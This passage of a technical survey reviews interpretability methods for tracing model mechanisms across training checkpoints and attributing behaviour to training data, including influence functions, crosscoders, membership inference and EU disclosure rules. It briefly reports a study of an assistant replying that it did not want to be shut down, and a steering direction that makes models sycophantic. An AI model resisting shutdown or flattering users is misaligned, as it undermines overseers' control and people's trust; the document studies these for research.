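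Real models have hidden episodes like the one in the bottom row. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences in which one of two names is repeated, and checked whether the model scored the other name, which is the right answer, higher. In one sentence, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is Mary. The 160M model started near chance, fell to 31.7% correct at step 2,000, and later got nearly every sentence right. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout, so the usual training curve did not show the drop in accuracy.

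At the low point, several attention heads were copying the repeated name into the answer, and the head that later suppresses this name had barely started to work. The share of its attention on the name's second mention rose from under 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. Putting that head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' scores.

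Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the activation at the second mention of the repeated name. This raised the right name's score relative to the wrong one's by 0.95 at the low point, but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Anyone with only the final weights would find that the activation was useful and have no reason to suspect that it had once caused errors.

### Why blended weights are not checkpoints

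Blending the weights of two released models produces a model that anyone can run, but training probably never passed through it. This limits the use of blends as substitutes for missing checkpoints, such as using an equal blend to represent the halfway point between the two models.

Suppose one weight, a, controls how strongly a model copies the repeated name, another weight, b, controls how strongly it suppresses that name, and the tendency to give the wrong name is a(1 − b). Training first raises a from 0 to 1 and then raises b from 0 to 1, so the tendency climbs to 1 and returns to 0. Blending the first and last models raises both weights together. If q is the last model's share of the blend, both weights equal q and the tendency is q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25. The researcher would therefore see only a small rise in the tendency, even though it reached 1 during training.

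Experiments on image classifiers confirm that the straight line can be a poor guide to the path training took. Frankle (2020) blended early checkpoints with the final weights in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*. In two of the networks, starting from about iteration 16 of 62,560, the loss rose along the line before it fell. The rise disappeared for checkpoints from later in training, but even then training may not have followed the line.

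The training path of a language model is closest to a straight line during reinforcement learning. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps. The line typically explained about 80% of the variation in RLVR and 40% in SFT. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that even RLVR checkpoints form a curved path overall, although the change along one main direction is nearly linear. Blending might therefore be a tolerable approximation for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from its base model with reinforcement learning alone. It is much harder to defend for an assistant that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn.

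Blends can be useful for other purposes, such as estimating the mix of data used to fine-tune a model, as Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did in *WARP*. For BERT, an older language model, their best estimates were off by an average of 4.7 percentage points with simple blends and 7.4 with the real checkpoints. They think the blends did better because real training is noisy. But if the blends had reproduced the checkpoints, both would have given the same estimates.

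### Following latents through pretraining

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) extended the crosscoder from two models to 32 checkpoints of the same model, at a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B. Each latent has a separate vector for every checkpoint, and plotting the vector's length over training shows when the latent appears and how strong it becomes. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would not give such a curve, because there is no reliable way to match latents between autoencoders.

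Some latents were present in the random starting weights. They dipped around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. Before then, the model mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. Most of the later latents lasted more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a latent that starts at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

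In the 6.9B model, latents that respond to the previous token appeared first, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is plausible because induction depends on information about previous tokens. The general claim that complex latents form later has weaker support. A language model rated 100 latents for complexity, and the ratings correlated only weakly (0.31) with when each latent peaked.

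Ge and colleagues also found that three latents replaced each other during training as the largest contributor to the 160M model's performance on subject-verb agreement. The task uses phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. A study of the final model would find only the latent that contributed most at the end of training.

This turnover can continue after a model has stopped improving. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from 1B models. They estimated E, the effect of removing a latent on the model's choice of verb, at each checkpoint, and calculated checkpoint c's share:

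|E_c| / (|E₁| + |E₂| + |E₃|)

Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off. Yet a latent for nouns formed from verbs had shares of 0%, 18% and 82% at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A latent for the word "woman" had shares of 55%, 10% and 34% at the same checkpoints, so comparing only the first and last would have missed the dip. The shares don't measure the size of an effect, so a latent with a share of 82% could still matter little.

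### Information that the answers do not show

Probes and answers can give different dates for the same ability. A model's answers depend on its readout, the last matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token. The readout is still changing early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested Pythia 6.9B on whether a singular or plural verb should come next. At step 512, a probe on the final activation was nearly perfect, while the model's choices were at chance. In small models they trained themselves, raising only the readout's learning rate closed a similar gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss. When answers date a mechanism to early in training, that date may therefore reflect changes in the readout more than in the mechanism.

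The gap can also last until the end of pretraining. In the decodable-state study, each prompt assigns a task to each of several items, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", adds distracting text, and asks for the task of one item. With six items, a probe's accuracy on Pythia 1.4B rose from 26% to 97% over the public checkpoints, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so the study could not determine when the information first appeared.

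It also tested when the model became able to use the information. Steering towards the correct answer repaired 9 of 324 failures at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000, so the model probably became responsive between these two steps. Steering towards the probe's answer repaired 1.9% of failures early in pretraining, 56 of the 298 at step 8,000, and 66.8% at the end. Much of the improvement after step 8,000 may have come from a better probe, since the model already responded to the correct answer by then. These conclusions are tentative because the steering used different layers at different checkpoints.

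The post-training results for OLMo 2 7B are harder to interpret. Failures and probe accuracy both changed mainly at SFT, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* warns that these results do not establish which stage formed the representation. The probe already scored 78.7% on the base model, far above chance, so the model must have represented much of the information before SFT.

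There was also no checkpoint from within SFT, so the change during that stage could have followed any row of the invented table. Even a full series of checkpoints would measure stage contrasts, not stage effects. The paper's source package lacks the raw results behind the stage figures, so outsiders would have to repeat the measurements to check them.

### Wide spacing and single runs

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a mechanism's formation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on prompts in which each label occurs only once. The model still answered with a label in 60% of cases after 315 billion training tokens and in 13% after 839 billion. The study had no checkpoint in between, so the drop could have been spread over all 524 billion tokens or happened within a small fraction of them.

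Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss a short phase of training. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), OLMo 2 1B's accuracy on addition rose from 2% to 37% in a final phase of about 51 billion tokens of selected data, little more than 1% of its training. The choice of early checkpoints matters too. He et al. used a crosscoder on Pythia 1B's readout weights and classed 24% of the crosscoder's latents as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, that fell to 0.02%.

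Checkpoints from a single run can't show whether another run would develop the same way. Dahiya and Blondin therefore examined nine more runs of Pythia 160M that differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy on the names fell below chance in all nine. A further run, with checkpoints every 50 steps, reached its lowest accuracy at step 2,850, compared with step 2,000 in the official model. In two GPT-2 runs, sensitivity to the repeated name again came before suppression, but a different head did the suppressing in each. The order of events may therefore be more consistent across runs than their exact timing or the component involved.

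### Releases and sizes as substitutes

Researchers who have only the final weights of each model in a family can compare the releases by date. Suppose a mechanism is absent from Qwen 2.5, weak in Qwen 3 and strong in Qwen 3.5. They can report that it first appeared in Qwen 3, which is useful for tracking a risk across products. They can't conclude that more training strengthened it, because the developer may have started each model from new random weights, with different data and sometimes a different architecture. Llama 1 and Llama 2, for example, were unrelated according to the ancestry test.

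That test is worth running on any such series. A few weight-only releases include two checkpoints from one run, such as Arcee AI's TrueBase and its ordinary base, but how the model changed between them is as unknown as how a base model changed into an assistant.

Model size is a worse substitute for training time, because a small finished model is not like a large unfinished one. OLMo 2 1B never learned to find the label that belongs to an item's class, even after 4 trillion tokens, while the 7B model could do so by 630 billion. In the decodable-state study, the probe stayed near chance throughout pretraining in Pythia 160M and 410M. Comparing finished models of different sizes can also miss a phase that every model went through. The finished Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B models all do well on the name task, but each ranked the wrong name above the right one earlier in training.

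A size series can still show which is the smallest model that has a mechanism, provided the developer trained each size separately on the same data. The two small Llama 3.2 models don't meet this condition because Meta pruned them from a larger model. A size series can also suggest the order in which mechanisms develop. If some models have only mechanism A, others have both A and B, and none has B alone, then B may depend on A. In that case, B should never appear before A during training, which researchers can test on the checkpoints of Pythia or Olmo.

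## Tracing behaviour to training data that was never released

A series of checkpoints can show when a mechanism formed, but not which training examples formed it. Finding those examples is called data attribution. Suppose an assistant refuses to discuss a certain historical event. The developer may have written 200 refusals on the subject, the pretraining text may have included thousands of news stories that avoid it, or the refusals may come from training on another model's outputs. Retraining the model without each of these groups in turn would be too expensive, so researchers try to estimate the effect of removing each one.

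### Influence functions

The usual estimate comes from influence functions, a technique from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define the influence of an example z on a measurement f as

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the trained weights.
- f is the number to explain, such as the log-probability of a refusal, and ∇f(θ) is the rate at which it changes with each weight.
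- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the training loss on z. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the weights, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that meet the most resistance.

Dividing I(z) by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in f from adding one copy of z. Removing a copy has the opposite effect.

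A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it always predicts the number θ, and its loss on an example z is (θ − z)². Training it on 100 numbers with an average of 3 gives θ = 3. Let f be the prediction, so ∇f = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 2, so H = 2. For the candidate z = 7, the gradient is 2(3 − 7) = −8, and the influence is −1 × ½ × (−8) = 4. Adding a 7 to the data should raise the prediction by about 4/100, to 3.04. Retraining on all 101 numbers would give their average, 307/101, or about 3.0396.

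The calculation gives 4 whether or not there was already a 7 among the 100 numbers. Someone who knows only that θ = 3 can score any number, but can't tell whether the model learned from a hundred 3s or from fifty 0s and fifty 6s. A language model's weights are far more informative than one number, but the formula still only scores examples the researcher already has and can't recover the missing ones. In a real network, H also depends on the training data, so an outsider would have to calculate it from substitute text.

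Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

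Even with the data, this falls well short of an explanation. The team could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed more influential passages. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but they calculated influence only for pretraining, so the cause could be in the fine-tuning data. The formula also assumes that training reached a unique best set of weights, which doesn't happen with large networks, and its estimates have often poorly matched the results of actual retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits, which is often what interpretability researchers want to explain.

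Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied it to circuits anyway and checked the results by retraining. They replaced f with a score for how well one attention head performs its function, and used only that head's weights. They retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which induction heads form. Leaving out the highest-ranked examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads during that period, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless repeated letters.

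The heads eventually became about equally strong in all these runs, so the selected examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. A researcher with only the influence scores could easily have claimed that XML files cause induction heads. The team calculated scores for the larger OLMo 2 models but did not retrain them, so those results lack this check.

### Matching text with OLMoTrace

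Searching the training data for the model's own words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ai2 tool that does this across 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per response. Its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a search works much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest passages of the response that occur word for word in the data, keeps those made of the least common tokens (about 23 passages for a typical response of 460 tokens), and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

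Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as having a causal effect on the output, and one of their examples shows why. OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and its line of working, which ends in 210, appears word for word in the post-training data. The model may have memorised the line, but any model that had learned the general formula would write the same line, and removing that one document would probably not change the output.

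A search for matching text can also miss a real source. The Hal scene shared few words with the assistant's reply. Renaming the variables in computer code is enough to break up a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this and found that, on passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source first or near the top.

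For a model such as Qwen, a researcher could only search for the model's outputs in Olmo's training data. The matches would probably include web pages that Qwen's developer also used, but a match would not be evidence that the developer had used that page.

### Asking whether one text was in the training data

Someone who suspects that a particular text was in the training data can try membership inference. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to the text, because training on a text raises that probability. But probability varies far more between texts than it changes when a model is trained on a text once. For example, a model will usually assign a higher probability to a plain encyclopedia entry that wasn't in its training data than to a strange poem that was.

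Many apparent successes come from poor test sets. Researchers often treat texts from before a model's cutoff date as members of the training set and later texts as non-members, but the two groups also differ in topic and style. Some classifiers that don't use the model at all do better on these test sets than the published attacks.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to train on. They then repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. The control was Ai2's own run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order.

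The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which then trained once on one document from each pair. This made each token of that document about 2% more probable on average, relative to the other document. The shift was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, so training has a detectable effect.

The usefulness of the trace depends on what the tester can compare the model with. In the table, AUC is the probability that a document from the training data scores higher than one that was left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data.

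| Model used for comparison | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52–0.57 | not reported |
| The public checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.60 | 87 |
| A rerun with the original data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Ai2's exactly matched run | 0.77 | 13 |

An outsider studying a weight-only model can't produce the last two rows because they require the developer's data. They have no comparison model for pretraining data. When studying post-training data, they can use the base model as a reasonable equivalent of the public checkpoint, although Banaei and colleagues did not test that case.

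Even the exactly matched run is a poor basis for a claim about a single document. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of those in the training data. If a researcher screened 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998. A score that allows for the noise in each document raised the catch rate to only 8.8%.

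Some documents are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic. Repetition helps even more. For scientific papers from arXiv, detection rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the last two figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. After Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

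Testing a collection of documents works much better than testing one, because the noise in individual documents averages out, but the comparison documents must come from the same source. Training on arXiv papers also made similar papers that Banaei and colleagues never used more probable, raising their log-probability by 0.042 per token, compared with an effect of 0.023 from training on the paper itself. When the team compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would not fix this, since the error is the same for every paper.

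A researcher who suspects that a developer trained on a public dataset of refusals may be unable to run this test, because it needs similar refusals that the developer could not have used, and such a set may not exist. The experiment also covered only one small model and a late stage of training. A document used once at the start of pretraining may leave a weaker trace, because much more training follows.

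### Finding substitute data from two sets of weights

A base model and its fine-tuned version contain another clue, which is the difference between their weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use it to choose texts from a public collection. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, a text x gets a high score when

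−∇L(x, θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

is large, which means that a training step on x would move the base towards the fine-tuned model.

Choosing the texts with the highest scores works badly because they tend to be near-copies of each other. The method instead builds a set of texts whose combined step points in the same direction as the change made by fine-tuning. Suppose the model has two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1). Two texts with steps of (2, 0) have the highest scores, 6 each, but together they don't change the second weight at all. Replacing one of them with a text whose step is (0, 1) gives a total of (2, 1), which is closer to the direction of (3, 1) even though the new text scores only 1. Morris and colleagues also blend the two models to stand in for missing checkpoints, and use only the last layer's gradients to save computation.

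The main test used GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 selected Wikipedia passages, labelled by the fine-tuned model, reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages labelled the same way and 88% for the original data. On two other tasks, the selected passages closed less than half of the gap between random passages and the original data. With Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on ordinary text, selection reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the original data.

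The selected texts were barely more like the original data than random texts were. On the news task, the average distance between the two datasets fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, and with Llama it hardly changed. The method of Morris and colleagues therefore finds data that has a similar effect, not the data the developer used. The news result would be wrong as attribution, because the original model had learned from news stories and the method could select only from Wikipedia.

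The results improve when the collection includes some of the true training data. But the experiments used one short stage of fine-tuning on 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens each, and assumed the researcher knew the optimiser and the number of steps. For a commercial assistant, the difference in weights combines the effects of several training stages with different objectives, and nobody has shown that the method can separate them.

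For interpretability, the substitute data may be most useful as a starting point for the controlled fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

### Estimating the mixture

WARP estimates what share of the fine-tuning data came from each domain, rather than looking for particular texts. Huang and colleagues take sample texts from every candidate domain and make 15 blends of the base and fine-tuned models. They measure how far a training step on each text would move each blend towards the fine-tuned model, then average the results by domain. A small neural network, trained on other models whose data mixtures are known, converts these averages into percentages.

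The best version's average error per domain was under 5 percentage points on BERT but 10.4 on GPT-2 small. Assuming that all domains had equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points. Estimates based on membership inference were off by 6.3 points on BERT and 14.1 on GPT-2. The improvement on GPT-2 is therefore modest. If a domain's true share was 30%, a typical error would put the estimate at about 20% or 40%.

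Both models have little more than 100 million parameters, and each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples. The "domains" were the categories of a single dataset, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. A researcher studying Llama would more likely want to know how much of the post-training data was code, mathematics or safety examples. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method works for models like Llama, which go through several kinds of training.

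WARP also needs a complete list of the domains. Its percentages always add up to 100, so if the list leaves out medical text, the method divides the medical share among the other domains without any sign that something is missing.

### Training data that models reproduce

Models can reproduce parts of their post-training data, just as Qwen2.5-Math can complete test questions. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B and searched the model's public SFT data for the example closest in meaning to each text.

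Many of the texts closely resembled a real example but were not exact copies. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same correct answer but different wrong options. A check based on matching characters would have missed it. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such checks undercount this kind of memorisation by at least a factor of ten.

Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced word for word some of the questions used in its reinforcement learning. This is surprising because that training rewards the model for its answers and never directly teaches it to write the questions. The probability of generating some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ after training.

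The team then trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated examples instead of the real SFT data. The new model did about as well on general knowledge (60.5% against 61.2%) and better on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%), but much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). These scores don't measure how much of the original data the team recovered, because text from a capable model can be useful for training even if none of it is copied, as ordinary distillation shows.

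Barbero and colleagues could recognise the reproduced examples only because both datasets are public. They also show text from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that looks like post-training data, but outsiders cannot check whether it was in that data. The most frequent outputs also do not show what was most common in post-training. OLMo was more likely to reproduce an example if its pretraining data contained similar ones. An apparent training example from a weights-only model is therefore a good lead, and it becomes much stronger evidence if the researcher finds a close match in a public dataset that predates the model.

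### What developers have to disclose

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the Spanish government's data portal (datos.gob.es, 2025), the rule has applied to new models on the EU market since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027. Developers fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), which has headings for the types of data and their overall size, among others. The Commission's accompanying *Explanatory Notice* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

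The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24. More summaries should therefore appear, including for weight-only models.

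A summary of the training data could supply the list of domains that WARP needs, or show that a developer used a certain type of data. It does not give researchers the training examples, so they still can't calculate influence scores for the real training set or retrain the model without part of it.

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, after the rule for new models took effect. Their model card, which is not the Commission's form, gives no dataset names, sizes or proportions in its data section. According to the card, DeepSeek's research team produced question-answer pairs for post-training "manually or automatically", and a small portion of them may be based on user input. A language model could have written the automatically produced answers, but the card doesn't specify which model, if any. A researcher who finds that V4 shares a habit with another company's assistant can't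 use the card to confirm or rule out distillation.

### Testing one suspected dataset

These methods are most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a public set of 10,000 refusals taught a weight-only assistant to avoid a subject. A researcher can first look for the dataset's name in the developer's summary and technical report. If it isn't there, they can check whether the assistant closely reproduces any of the refusals, including their odd details, and whether the base model does too.

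They can then measure how much more probable the refusals are under the assistant than under the base model, and compare this with the same measurement for refusals from the same source that appeared only after the assistant's release. The 87 pairs in the OLMo experiment are at best a rough guide to the sample size needed. Developers often train on SFT data more than once, which should make detection easier, but later training stages may make it harder. A clear difference would be decent evidence that the assistant was trained on the dataset or a close copy of it. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that it wasn't, since training on the refusals may not leave a measurable trace.

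To connect the dataset with the behaviour, the researcher can fine-tune the base model on it, with a suitable control, and look for the same mechanism. If both experiments succeed, the dataset was probably in the training data and can produce the mechanism, which makes it a strong candidate for the cause. The developer may still have used 50,000 private refusal examples that would have had the same effect on their own.

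## Repeating a finding in fully open model families

A researcher who has found a mechanism in Qwen but can't see Qwen's training data can look for the same mechanism in Olmo, where the data and checkpoints are public. This is only useful if Olmo does the same thing in a similar way, so it makes sense to check that before asking about causes:

1. Give both models the same questions, each in its usual prompt format, and check that the open model shows the behaviour about as strongly.
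2. Find the direction or component again in the open model, using the same procedure, and repeat the intervention with the same controls.
3. Only then use the open model's checkpoints or data to look for the cause.

| Step | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | More than one developer's training can produce the behaviour | The training may differ, the open model may be too weak, or the prompt may not suit it |
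| Intervention | Both models probably depend on a similar mechanism | The open model may use another mechanism, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place |
| Cause | The researcher knows a cause in the open model and has a candidate for the other | Several kinds of training may each be enough, or the effect may be too small to measure |

Similar strength matters because of the second step. If Qwen refuses 90% of harmful requests and Olmo only 30%, removing Olmo's refusal direction can't lower its refusal rate by more than 30 points, so the intervention would look weaker in Olmo even if it eliminated every refusal.

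Even if the third step succeeds, the weight-only model's training history remains unknown, which matters if that is the model people use. But the researcher can now test a prediction. If a certain kind of example created the mechanism in Olmo, fine-tuning Qwen's base model on similar examples should create it there too.

The introspection study skipped the second step when it moved from Gemma to OLMo.

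### When the open model is weaker

A failure at the first step is hard to interpret if the open model is smaller or less capable. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model has to work out the rule and label a new sentence. OLMo 2 1B never learned to do this, but the 7B model did. Someone who tried only the 1B model could have concluded that the mechanism existed only in the weight-only models.

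The same study found the mechanism in another family's models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so size is not the whole explanation. A better control is a weaker model from the weight-only family, chosen to match the open model's scores on general tests. If the weaker Qwen model shows the behaviour and Olmo doesn't, lack of ability is less likely to explain Olmo's result. The researcher can also try an easier version of the task, or keep only the questions that both models answer correctly.

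### What counts as the same mechanism

The second step needs a definition of "the same", preferably written down before looking. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, form at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

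Trott compared when and where attention heads that attend to the previous token form in Pythia models, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes. The heads formed around training step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more, even between seeds. Finding a mechanism in a different layer or head therefore doesn't mean that a replication has failed. Trott measured where these heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, and more complicated mechanisms may be less regular.

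*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applies the first of these standards. Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B all have heads that store each sentence's class at its label and heads that later look up the matching label, but the specific heads differ between models.

Agreement between two models is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the experiment could have failed, and the same study shows that some interventions succeed in any model. The researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then copied what attention reads at the label tokens into the original prompt's run, at every layer. This reproduced the changed answer exactly in all three models, but the researchers note that it would do so in any transformer, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. Copying from layers 21–29 alone was not guaranteed to work, and in SmolLM3 it transferred 53% of the effect.

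### Two partial replications

Dahiya and Blondin repeated part of their Pythia study in OLMo-1B. After 4 billion tokens of training, the model chose the right name in 43.7% of sentences, slightly below chance. By the end of training, it chose correctly every time. When they replaced the activation at the repeated name's second mention, the right name's relative score rose by 0.045 in the early model and fell by 5.14 in the final model.

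Both changes have the same sign as in Pythia, where they were +0.95 and −4.12, so the activation's role seems to reverse during training in both families. But the early effect is about twenty times smaller in OLMo. Dahiya and Blondin tested only one early OLMo checkpoint, and the model may have done worse at another. They tested their explanation in terms of individual heads only in Pythia.

The result in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, is more ambiguous. Activation patching in Qwen showed that the presented text mattered most in the early layers and the output position in the late ones. OLMo 3.1 32B Think had the same pattern, but the shift from one to the other came much earlier. The effect the study calls a consensus gate had a ratio of 3.4 in OLMo, compared with 7.7 in Qwen.

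The researchers attribute the weaker effect in OLMo Think to the prompt. Qwen has a mode for answering without reasoning, but OLMo Think doesn't, so they had to give it an empty reasoning block, which was unlike anything in its training. This explanation is plausible because accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tests when Karouzos and colleagues suppressed reasoning in the same way in the 7B Think model. But a real difference between the families would also produce a weaker effect. Repeating the experiment on OLMo 3.1 Instruct, which normally answers without reasoning, would help to decide between the two explanations.

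### Testing for a shared feature with a crosscoder

Researchers can't add a direction found in Qwen directly to Olmo's activations. The two models started from different random weights, so the entries of their activation vectors don't correspond, and the vectors may not even have the same number of entries. A crosscoder trained on both models might translate the direction from Qwen to Olmo.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned the tokens before training the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared latents, so the researchers reserved 5% of the latents for a single model and fixed the other model's vectors for those latents at zero.

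To test the translation, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They selected the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged the Qwen vectors of the same latents:

v_Q = Σ sⱼ d_Qⱼ / Σ sⱼ

Here d_Qⱼ is latent j's vector in Qwen, and sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the original direction and latent j's vector in Llama. Adding v_Q to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

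They also tested whether the supposedly exclusive latents were really exclusive to one model. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. The translation failed for a Qwen latent that promotes the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent that promotes American exceptionalism, each of which had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

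To run the equivalent test on a finding in Qwen, a researcher could train a crosscoder on Qwen and Olmo, use it to translate the direction from Qwen to Olmo, and steer Olmo with the translated direction. If Olmo's behaviour changes as Qwen's did, this shows that Olmo can respond to a corresponding direction. To show that Olmo uses that direction, the researcher still has to remove it and see whether the behaviour weakens.

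A failed translation is weaker evidence. The crosscoder found the American exceptionalism latent with only two of three random seeds, so a single run can miss a real feature. On artificial data, reserving latents helped the crosscoder find more of the truly exclusive concepts, but it generally produced more false ones too. Even a correct result concerns only the representation, so Llama may be able to state the Party's positions accurately without having a direction that matches Qwen's. The study compared only two pairs of models, neither of which included Olmo, and did not identify what in training produced the features.

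### Open models that disagree with each other

At the third step, the answer can depend on which open model the researcher picks. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model has to choose from:

B = exp(average entropy per token)

If a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, B is 2. The study measured how much each training stage reduced B on a creative-writing task.

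| Model | Reduction from SFT | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

A researcher with only the 7B model would say that SFT does most of the narrowing, and one with only the 13B model would say DPO. In a third set of open checkpoints, from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT reduced B from 4.05 to 2.35 and DPO only to 2.17. The study attributes the disagreement to differences in scale and recipe. Some of it could also be chance, since there is one task and one training run for each model. (The raw values of B can't be compared between families, because a tokenizer with longer tokens tends to give a lower B.)

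In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues found a similar difference between the 7B Olmo 3 models they compared. DPO narrowed the range of meanings in Instruct's answers far more than in Think's. The final reinforcement learning stage then widened the range slightly in Think and narrowed it slightly in Instruct.

They link these differences to the data, because Instruct's SFT responses came from a wider range of sources than Think's. They also rule out the chain of reasoning as the cause of the similarity among Think's answers, because suppressing the reasoning left the answers just as similar. The evidence about the data is less direct, because the two SFT stages had different starting points.

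The choice of measure can reverse the result. On creative writing, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while that for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who repeated the study using only variety of wording would have concluded that post-training makes stories more diverse.

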